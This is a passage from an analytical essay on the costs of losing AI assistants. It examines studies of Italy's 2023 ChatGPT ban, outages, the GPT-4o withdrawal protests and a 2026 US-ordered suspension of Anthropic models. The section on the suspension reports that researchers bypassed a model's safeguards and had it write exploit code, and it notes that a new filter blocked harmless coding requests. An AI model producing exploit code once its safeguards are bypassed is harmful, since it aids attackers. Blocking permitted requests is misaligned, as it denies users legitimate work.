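| 1 to 4 weeks after the ban | +1% |

Comparing the four weeks of the ban with the eight weeks before it reproduces the 6.4% drop. Italian developers had been unusually productive in February, well before the ban, and the drop is only about 4% when compared with the last four weeks before it. Output had already declined in March. That decline may be due to chance, since no week before the ban differs significantly from the baseline, but part of the 6.4% could also come from a trend that had already begun.

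Bonabi and colleagues also counted how often developers reviewed other people's code, reported problems or joined discussions. This activity didn't clearly change during the ban, but afterwards it was 9.6% higher than before the ban. They treat the increase as a benefit of ChatGPT, but developers had ChatGPT both before and after the ban, so access alone can't explain it. Postponed reviews might explain it, but the largest increase (21%) came in the third week after access returned, when most people would already have caught up.

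### A second study with a different answer

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined the same ban and found no clear effect on overall output. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. They recorded whether each user had done any productive work each day.

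On an average day, 23% of users had. The ban changed that share by an insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Italians did become less likely to close an issue (mark a bug report or request as dealt with). The daily chance fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or about a third.

Less experienced developers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to be active on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they couldn't spot. But these developers also spent about eight more minutes a day on GitHub, a 16% increase, so some may have produced more because they worked longer.

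Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's four-day window was too short to detect the effect. The short window can't be the whole explanation, because all four days fall in the first week of the ban, when Bonabi and colleagues found the largest drop.

The two teams also measured output differently. If a developer makes two commits on a Tuesday instead of four, one measure falls by half and the other doesn't change. This difference may not explain much either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions. Bonabi and colleagues also included weekends, when many hobbyists write code, and some of their comparison countries were different.

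The overall results are closer than they seem. Kreitmeir and Raschky's margin of error ranges from a 4% fall in the share of active developers to a 9% rise. Bonabi and colleagues' margin of error for the first week of the ban ranges from a 2% to a 14% fall in output. If the two measures move together, a fall of 2% to 4% would be consistent with both studies.

Their results for inexperienced developers are much harder to reconcile. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky, who defined inexperience more broadly and studied a shorter period, found a gain, but it shrank after the second day and so might have become a loss later. Until someone analyses both datasets with the same definitions, the ban provides little reliable evidence on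 whether beginners depend on AI more than experts do.

An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study shows how much the results depend on the sample and measure. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on about 8,000 people and counted releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, releases fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. There was no such fall among people who listed no organisation, and neither group's total activity changed significantly.

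A release is closer to a finished product than a commit is, but even developers who listed an organisation published one on only 2.4% of days. Counts of such a rare event can vary widely by chance, and developers can easily put off a release for two days. The 2024 version doesn't use releases as a main measure.

### Getting around the block

In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had lost those two days partly because they were looking for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can get around it by making a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher.

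Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the number of people using Tor bridges also rose by about 9% that week. Tor is a network that hides where its users are, and bridges are entry points that are harder for websites and censors to recognise. Neither figure shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Google's index measures relative interest rather than the number of searches, and some people probably looked up VPNs and then gave up.

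Evading the block would have been harder at work, since many organisations forbid VPNs on their networks. Bertomeu and colleagues also point out that many open-source developers work for themselves or for small firms with fewer restrictions. Studies of GitHub may therefore understate the effect on people such as bank employees, who couldn't easily get around the block.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out evasion by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they assumed few people were using VPNs. They got similar results, but the search data suggest that interest in evasion peaked that week, so this check doesn't show that VPNs had little influence.

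Developers could also turn to other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types and remained available. If people had switched to Copilot, the ban should have done less harm to projects in languages that it fully supported. Productivity fell by 5% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider these results similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference may well be due to chance, but it is in the direction that switching would produce.

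Other chatbots were probably less important. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe yet.

### From the average developer to the average user

Neither team could see which developers had used ChatGPT. The estimates are averages over everyone in Italy, including people who had never opened it. If the ban affected only those who lost access, then

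average effect = share who lost access × effect on each of them

Dividing the average effect by the share gives the effect on each person who lost ChatGPT. For the 6.4% fall, the results are:

| Share of developers who lost ChatGPT | Average fall in their output |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 10% | 64% |

Experiments in real workplaces help to narrow the range. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that generative AI typically raises productivity in these experiments by 15% to 30%. Losing such a tool would reduce output by 13% to 23%, because someone who produces 100 units without the tool and 130 with it would lose 30 of the 130.

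Such losses would produce an average fall of 6.4% only if between 28% and 49% of Italian developers lost access to ChatGPT. That is a high share for a chatbot that was four months old, especially since it excludes people who evaded the ban. If the true average fall was 4%, the share would only need to be between 17% and 31%, which is easier to believe.

The 15% fall among the newest developers is harder to accept. Even if losing ChatGPT cut each user's output by 23%, two-thirds of these developers would have had to be relying on it for their open-source work to produce a fall that large. They may have benefited more from ChatGPT than other people did, but chance or differences between countries could also have inflated the estimate.

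Scaling up an estimate also scales up its uncertainty. If 30% of developers lost ChatGPT, the margin of error for the fall in the average user's output runs from about 8% to 35%. The calculation also assumes that the ban affected only people who used ChatGPT, but a developer who never used it might have produced less because she was waiting for code from a colleague who did.

### Share prices and financial analysts

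Investors also reacted to the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They found that during the ban, shares in firms whose work ChatGPT could most easily assist fell about 9% behind shares in less exposed firms. The effect was greater for small and young firms. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

Four weeks of lost output can't explain a 9% fall in share price. Suppose a company's shares are worth 15 times its annual profit. If it earned nothing for a month, it would lose one-twelfth of a year's profit, or about 0.6% of its value. A 9% fall equals about 16 months of profit.

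Investors may have feared a long ban or further restrictions on AI in Italy. The gap between the two groups of firms didn't close in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits a lasting worry about regulation better than a temporary loss of output. The study covers only one month in one country, so the exposed firms may also have done badly for unrelated reasons.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the fall in share prices. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so bad news about a company can't easily explain the difference. Forecasts also became less accurate.

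Unlike the GitHub research, this study includes evidence of who was using AI. AI-text detection software suggested that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, and the effects were larger for those whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. Such software makes mistakes, but we would expect this pattern if losing ChatGPT caused the fall in forecasts.

### Share trading when ChatGPT fails

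Outages happen more often than bans, so researchers can combine several of them instead of relying on one event. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines American share trading during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, the three researchers found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of about two hours.

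Trading volume was about 10% lower than average during the outages. It began to fall only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyse information before trading rather than to place trades. The effect was stronger for companies that had published news just before or during an outage. It was also stronger among professional investors than among people trading for themselves.

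A 10% drop in trading seems large for early 2023. If investors who relied on ChatGPT accounted for a fifth of all trading, they would have had to cut their trading by half within hours to produce it. Other investors may also have traded less because there were fewer people to trade with, and with only eight outages, chance could have affected the estimate. The timing of the drop and its link with company news are better evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT than the size of the drop is of how many did.

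A fall in trading also does not necessarily hurt anyone. An investor who misses a bad trade because ChatGPT is down may end up richer. Cheng and colleagues found evidence that trading with AI helps share prices reflect information in the long run. That would be a benefit, but it is hard to judge its size from two hours with fewer trades.

### Delayed work and lost work

An outage of a few hours mostly shows how much work people put off. Suppose a developer usually finishes six tasks a day. Her assistant fails on Tuesday, and she finishes three. On Wednesday she finishes eight, because she catches up on two of the tasks she missed. The outage has cost her one task:

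loss = shortfall during the outage − extra work afterwards = 3 − 2 = 1

A researcher who looked only at Tuesday would overstate the worker's loss at three tasks, and one who treated Wednesday as a normal day would overstate it further, at five. To measure the true loss, researchers have to keep counting until output is back to normal.

How much people can catch up after an outage depends on the work. The customer-support agents couldn't ask callers to ring back once the assistant was working again, but a developer can often put a task off until then. Few tasks can wait the four weeks that the Italian ban lasted, so the ban is a better guide to a long suspension than the outages are, even though its estimates are uncertain.

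Outages may also overstate the daily cost of a long suspension, since few people reorganise their work for a two-hour failure.

### From the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026

Italian developers lost access to a chatbot they had used for at most four months, so their skills had had little time to decline. They generally had to copy its code from a browser window. In 2026, many developers hand whole tasks to coding agents, programs that edit files, run tests and submit the results themselves.

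This change means a general suspension would reduce output more, for two reasons. Far more people would be affected, so the average loss would be larger even if the loss per user stayed the same. If 80% of developers lost a tool that had raised their output by 30%, average output would fall by 18%. Each user would probably also lose more, because agents do a larger share of the work.

Losing a single product may matter less than it did in 2023, however, because users have better alternatives. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who lost one of the two Claude models withdrawn in June 2026 with 8,908 who used another Claude model throughout. Most of the 297 switched to that other model.

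Access to the withdrawn model raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (margin of error −1.4 to +4.3). Developers' use of the model was 54 percentage points higher on average when it was available, so Hua divides the effect by 0.54 to estimate the effect on each pull request that used it, which gives 2.7 points (margin of error −2.6 to +8.0). The developers also opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the 19-day withdrawal, although this count has no reliable comparison group.

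The study had little chance of detecting a small loss of quality. Projects were already accepting over 90% of these developers' pull requests, and in a sample that Hua checked, the developers had approved and merged 95% of their accepted changes themselves. They had also had access to the new model for only three days before they lost it. The results suggest that losing the best model does little immediate harm when a good one remains, but they provide no evidence about losing every coding agent.

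Commit and pull request counts have also become a less reliable measure of developers' work. GitHub said in August 2026 that commits had doubled in four months (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*), and its *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers as developers build with agents. Suppose a developer makes 5 commits a week by hand and her agents make another 45. If the agents stop working, her commits fall by 90%, but the value of her work may fall much less if many of the agents' changes were trivial.

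Campbell reports that the extra traffic also contributed to a recent GitHub outage. When GitHub is down, developers can't record their work there even if their assistants are running normally. Researchers studying an AI outage in 2026 would have to make sure they weren't measuring a GitHub failure instead.

Several assistants can also fail together. Oh and colleagues mention a fault at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same morning. Walker (2026) calls this unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

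Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first failure began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and lasted 34 minutes, and that a second followed later. Anthropic's problems ended by 9:16 a.m., and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody had publicly confirmed a common cause for the outages.

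No published study appears to have measured what happened to output that morning. Researchers could compare people in different time zones, because the failures began during working hours in New York and Rome but shortly before midnight in Tokyo. This comparison would test the effect of losing several mature assistants at once, which studies of the Italian ban could not do. But the assistants were down together only briefly, and OpenAI said its first failure affected only some users, so many people could probably wait or switch to another assistant.

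Agents also make it harder to predict how much work an outage would delay and how much it would prevent entirely. If an outage at midnight stops an agent that a developer left running overnight, she may lose part of the next day. She might then catch up faster than she could by hand by running several agents at once, if the company running them has enough computing power for everyone doing the same.

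## When a model is withdrawn: protest, workarounds and opinion

Counts of commits and share trades measure only what people produced without an assistant. Two model withdrawals provide evidence of how much people minded and what they did to regain access. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after complaints, and retired it six months later. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. Both companies kept their other models running, so nobody had to go without an assistant.

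### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users could no longer choose GPT-4o. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

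Users who chose the restored model did not always get replies from it. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional. This gave the protesters a new complaint, and they kept posting.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune that users were "revolting" again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said newer models let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

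The second protest may have failed because users had two weeks' notice, because the replacement had improved or because fewer people still used the old model. All three had changed since August, so the case can't show which mattered most.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available through the API, the interface that lets other programs use OpenAI's models. But Wu notes that the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, and that the latest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024. People with the skill to use the API could therefore still use a version of GPT-4o, but not quite the same one they had used in ChatGPT.

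### What the protesters missed

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. 6% did both, so nearly half of the posts about practical reliance also expressed attachment.

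One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Most posts (59%) did not fit any of Lai's ten categories.

Many people also objected to having no say. Lai concludes that taking away their choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about users' rights. To test this, Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about rights or consent, and for phrases about lost choice, graded by how coercive they made the change sound.

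As Lai acknowledges, such a search can show only that the two kinds of language occur together. Someone who is already angry may write about both coercion and rights. But the conclusion fits earlier research, which Lai cites, showing that people adapt better when they can choose whether to switch and resist more when a change is openly imposed, as a government suspension would be on everyone.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), by contrast, suggests that theories of attachment support reading the protest as grief rather than as a rational judgment about lost capability. Grief probably explains many of the posts, but some people had specific complaints about quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction. According to this user, GPT-4o had noticed irony and symbolism without prompting, whereas GPT-5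 made things up and pretended to have read the story. A model that gave better critiques would satisfy that user even if it had no warmth.

The same collection includes someone who panicked when ChatGPT was down for a few days and told it "I missed you" once it was back. Losing the whole service is closer to a suspension than losing one model is, but this is only one person's reaction.

Wu studied the protest for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts by theme. Wu finds that people wanted to keep the model, but also questioned whether its successors were adequate replacements and how OpenAI managed changes to models already in use.

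### How many people were protesting?

Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of about four each. At the same rate, the posts in Wu's collection would have come from about 15,500 people. The true number is probably lower, because committed campaigners had eight months to keep posting. Even 15,500 people would be a very small share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

A small, unhappy group can dominate what people read about a withdrawal. Suppose a million people lose a model. A thousand of them are devastated, and half of those post four times each, making 2,000 posts. The other 999,000 hardly care, and one in 10,000 of them writes a single complaint, adding about 100 posts. The devastated users make up 0.1% of the total but write 95% of the posts. If they posted twice as often, the protest would look nearly twice as big, even though the median user felt the same.

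The share of users who still chose GPT-4o each day in January, 0.1%, is a poor guide to how many people minded losing it in August. OpenAI restored the model that month for paying users. If only subscribers could choose it in January, and one user in twenty subscribed, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. By January, users had also had nearly six months to get used to its successors, and some may have left ChatGPT altogether.

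Even 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people, far more than posted under the hashtag. Most of GPT-4o's remaining daily users evidently didn't join the campaign on X, so we can't tell from the number of posts how many people were attached to the model or how the typical user felt.

The August reversal shows that a company may yield to a minority, particularly one that pays. A government would have different reasons for suspending assistants and might be harder to persuade, but it would hear from the same kinds of people first. They would probably include many of the small share of users who put a very high price on a month of access.

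### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable the models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

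The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could write the same code, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for semiconductor sales to China, but had never issued one this broad. Customers therefore had to judge the suspension largely from the account of a company that opposed it. A suspension that the government explained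 and the companies supported might meet less resistance.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, over 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that the company agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and that the government could bring the restrictions back.

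Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it. Few could have rebuilt their work around it or forgotten how to manage without it in that time. They still had Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model a week earlier. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 80% for Fable 5. The suspension left most people as well equipped as they had been at the start of the month.

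### What developers switched to

Hua's study of 297 developers found little effect on their output and also recorded which models they used. The table covers pull requests that credited Claude as a co-author.

| Period | Named Fable 5 | Named Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three days with Fable 5 | 82.3% | not reported here |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 74.6% |
| 2–15 July, after its return | 26.9% | not reported here |

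Hua's main results give Opus 4.8's share only for the suspension, when it was the strongest Claude model left. Almost all of these developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day. The Italians who looked for VPNs in 2023 could use them to appear to be in a country where ChatGPT still worked, but Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off everywhere, so the only practical workaround was to use another model.

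Only about a quarter of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5 after it came back. The drop is poor evidence that they had lost interest or found they didn't need it, because the terms had changed too. Before the suspension, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost as part of a promotion. When it returned, Anthropic let them spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it and planned to charge for each use after 7 July. A new safety filter also blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8.

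These figures also don't measure how many developers moved to a rival company, because a pull request written with OpenAI's tools wouldn't credit Claude. The Next Web reported that people who had been testing Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to older Claude models, and called this a significant downgrade for programming. A week into the suspension, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief described developers combining several models to get close to Fable 5's performance at a reasonable price.

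### Did customers leave for Chinese models?

The suspension seemed to benefit Chinese companies, whose models people can download and run on their own computers, so a government order to an American company can't stop them from using the models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that shares in Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, when it released its GLM-5.2 model. Price was another attraction of Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5.

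*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentary on the suspension, argued that Z.ai had taken customers from Anthropic. It based this on traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The last column of the table is Anthropic's share multiplied by the total.

| Week in June 2026 | Z.ai's share | Anthropic's share | All traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens |
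|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 0% | 19.1% | 24 | 4.6 |
| 9–15 | 0% | 20.7% | 29 | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 4.7% | 17.7% | 32 | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 32 | 5.6 |

Anthropic's traffic fell after the week of Fable 5's release. But in the last week of June, with the model still unavailable, traffic was more than a fifth higher than before the release. Anthropic lost market share mainly because the rest of the market grew faster.

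The daily figures give even less support to the idea that the suspension drove people to Z.ai. Its models handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of all traffic rather than the 0% in the weekly table. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, they handled only 50 billion. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday, as developers got access to GLM-5.2. If developers had been desperate for a replacement, some of that increase should have come on Monday. Most of them probably came because GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, though the suspension may have made them more willing to try it.

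OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. A company that has built Claude into its own software and had its lawyers approve the contract would take longer to leave, so if it stayed through the 19 days, that wouldn't show it was satisfied.

### Who complained, and about whom

On 14 June, more than a hundred executives from technology and cybersecurity companies wrote to the government asking it to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", meaning the people who find and fix security flaws before attackers can use them.

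Security teams probably lost more than the average developer. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that the suspension cut short an early period in which companies could experiment with such models for defence. Those weeks may have hurt security teams even if other customers hardly noticed.

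Gloster also warned that blunt restrictions could split teams and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". The order covered only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American engineer could have kept Fable 5 while a Canadian colleague lost it, and the obvious workaround would have been for the Canadian to ask the American to run the query. Cutting everyone off removed that temptation and any resentment over unequal access, but it took the model away from many people the government had not meant to exclude.

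European executives worried less about these two models than about what the US government might switch off next. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, as saying that "almost nobody took seriously" the possibility that the United States could cut off access. Warner added that Europe had no ready alternative. Some European lawmakers called this US power a "kill switch".

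That concern didn't necessarily make companies want to leave. Birchall cites research by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 43% of organisations said cost and performance mattered more than keeping control of their AI within their own country. Warner said most executives he spoke to still put cost and performance first. CUDO Compute has a commercial interest in the subject, and its research appears to predate the suspension, so it doesn't show how a longer suspension would have affected organisations' views.

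People's anger also shifted from the government to Anthropic. *Quantitative Analysis* followed discussion on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and found that anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and then faded, while distrust of Anthropic grew. Some users thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic's business practices had overtaken complaints about the government.

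These are one commentator's readings of two forums, so they are weak evidence about customers in general, but a later episode is consistent with them. Within a week of getting Fable 5 back, users were protesting Anthropic's plan to make it pay-per-use. Anthropic responded by extending subscribers' access until 12 July (Android Authority, 2026). A government that suspended assistants might therefore share the blame with the companies, especially if they changed prices or limits when access returned.

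### Why silence can mislead

Both Lai and Wu draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described two responses to a service that gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Their loyalty to the service affects which they choose.

When a company withdraws one model, switching to another is easy. Someone who used GPT-4o to write product descriptions could try GPT-5, Claude or Gemini the same afternoon, and had little reason to post about it. The people who complained most were those for whom no other model would do, because they felt attached to GPT-4o or had spent months learning how to get what they wanted from it.

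If every assistant were suspended, users couldn't switch to another. Suppose 100 people use assistants at work. When one model is withdrawn, 95 switch to another and five complain. If all assistants were withdrawn, the 95 might work more slowly without protest, or 40 of them might complain too. We can't tell which from the first withdrawal, because the 95 who stayed silent had found a replacement.

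Most users' silence is therefore good evidence about withdrawing a single model but very weak evidence about suspending them all. The outcry, on the other hand, may overstate how much people would mind a suspension. GPT-4o's most devoted users were grieving for a particular personality, and some might mind a temporary suspension less than a permanent retirement because they would expect to get the same model back.

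### Polls about slowing or stopping AI

Opinion polls include people who neither post online nor write to ministers, but their answers depend on what would be stopped. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about two-thirds of American adults said AI was advancing too fast. A person can agree with that and still want to keep today's assistant as it is, because if companies stopped developing new models, she would lose only future improvements.

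The Fable 5 suspension was closer to that kind of pause than to a general switch-off. It returned customers to the models available the previous week, and most carried on. Their reaction suggests that users could tolerate a short delay in getting better models. People answering a poll can also support such a delay more easily than the loss of tools they already have.

In a YouGov poll, 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely. That question was closer to one about losing an assistant, since abolition would remove respondents' own assistants too. But some may not have considered what they would do without one, and others may never have used one.

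Abolition is also permanent, and people can feel differently about a temporary break. Far more of the student TikTok users would give up money for a joint four-week break than preferred a world without the app. If people felt the same way about AI assistants, a question about permanent abolition would understate support for a month's suspension. But TikTok is a poor model for a tool people need at work, so support for a suspension could just as well be lower than support for abolition.

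People who support banning a product won't necessarily stop using it on their own. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many parents wanted AI off limits to all students but let their own teenager use it. A poll could correctly find majority support for restricting AI even if most of those supporters still used it. Some would see no contradiction because they wanted a rule that applied to everyone, while others might change their minds once the rule applied to them.

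A pollster could measure how much people overlook their own loss by varying the wording of a question. The pollster would ask a random half of respondents whether they would support switching off all AI assistants in the country for a month, and ask the other half the same question with the words "including any that you use yourself" added. If 50% of the first group and 35% of the second said yes, the reminder would have reduced support by 15 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference would be about four points.

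Respondents could answer even the second version without giving anything up. The pollster could test whether supporters meant it by offering them a small payment to go without their own assistant for a week and checking who did. Those who refused might still be sincere, though, because their colleagues would still have assistants.
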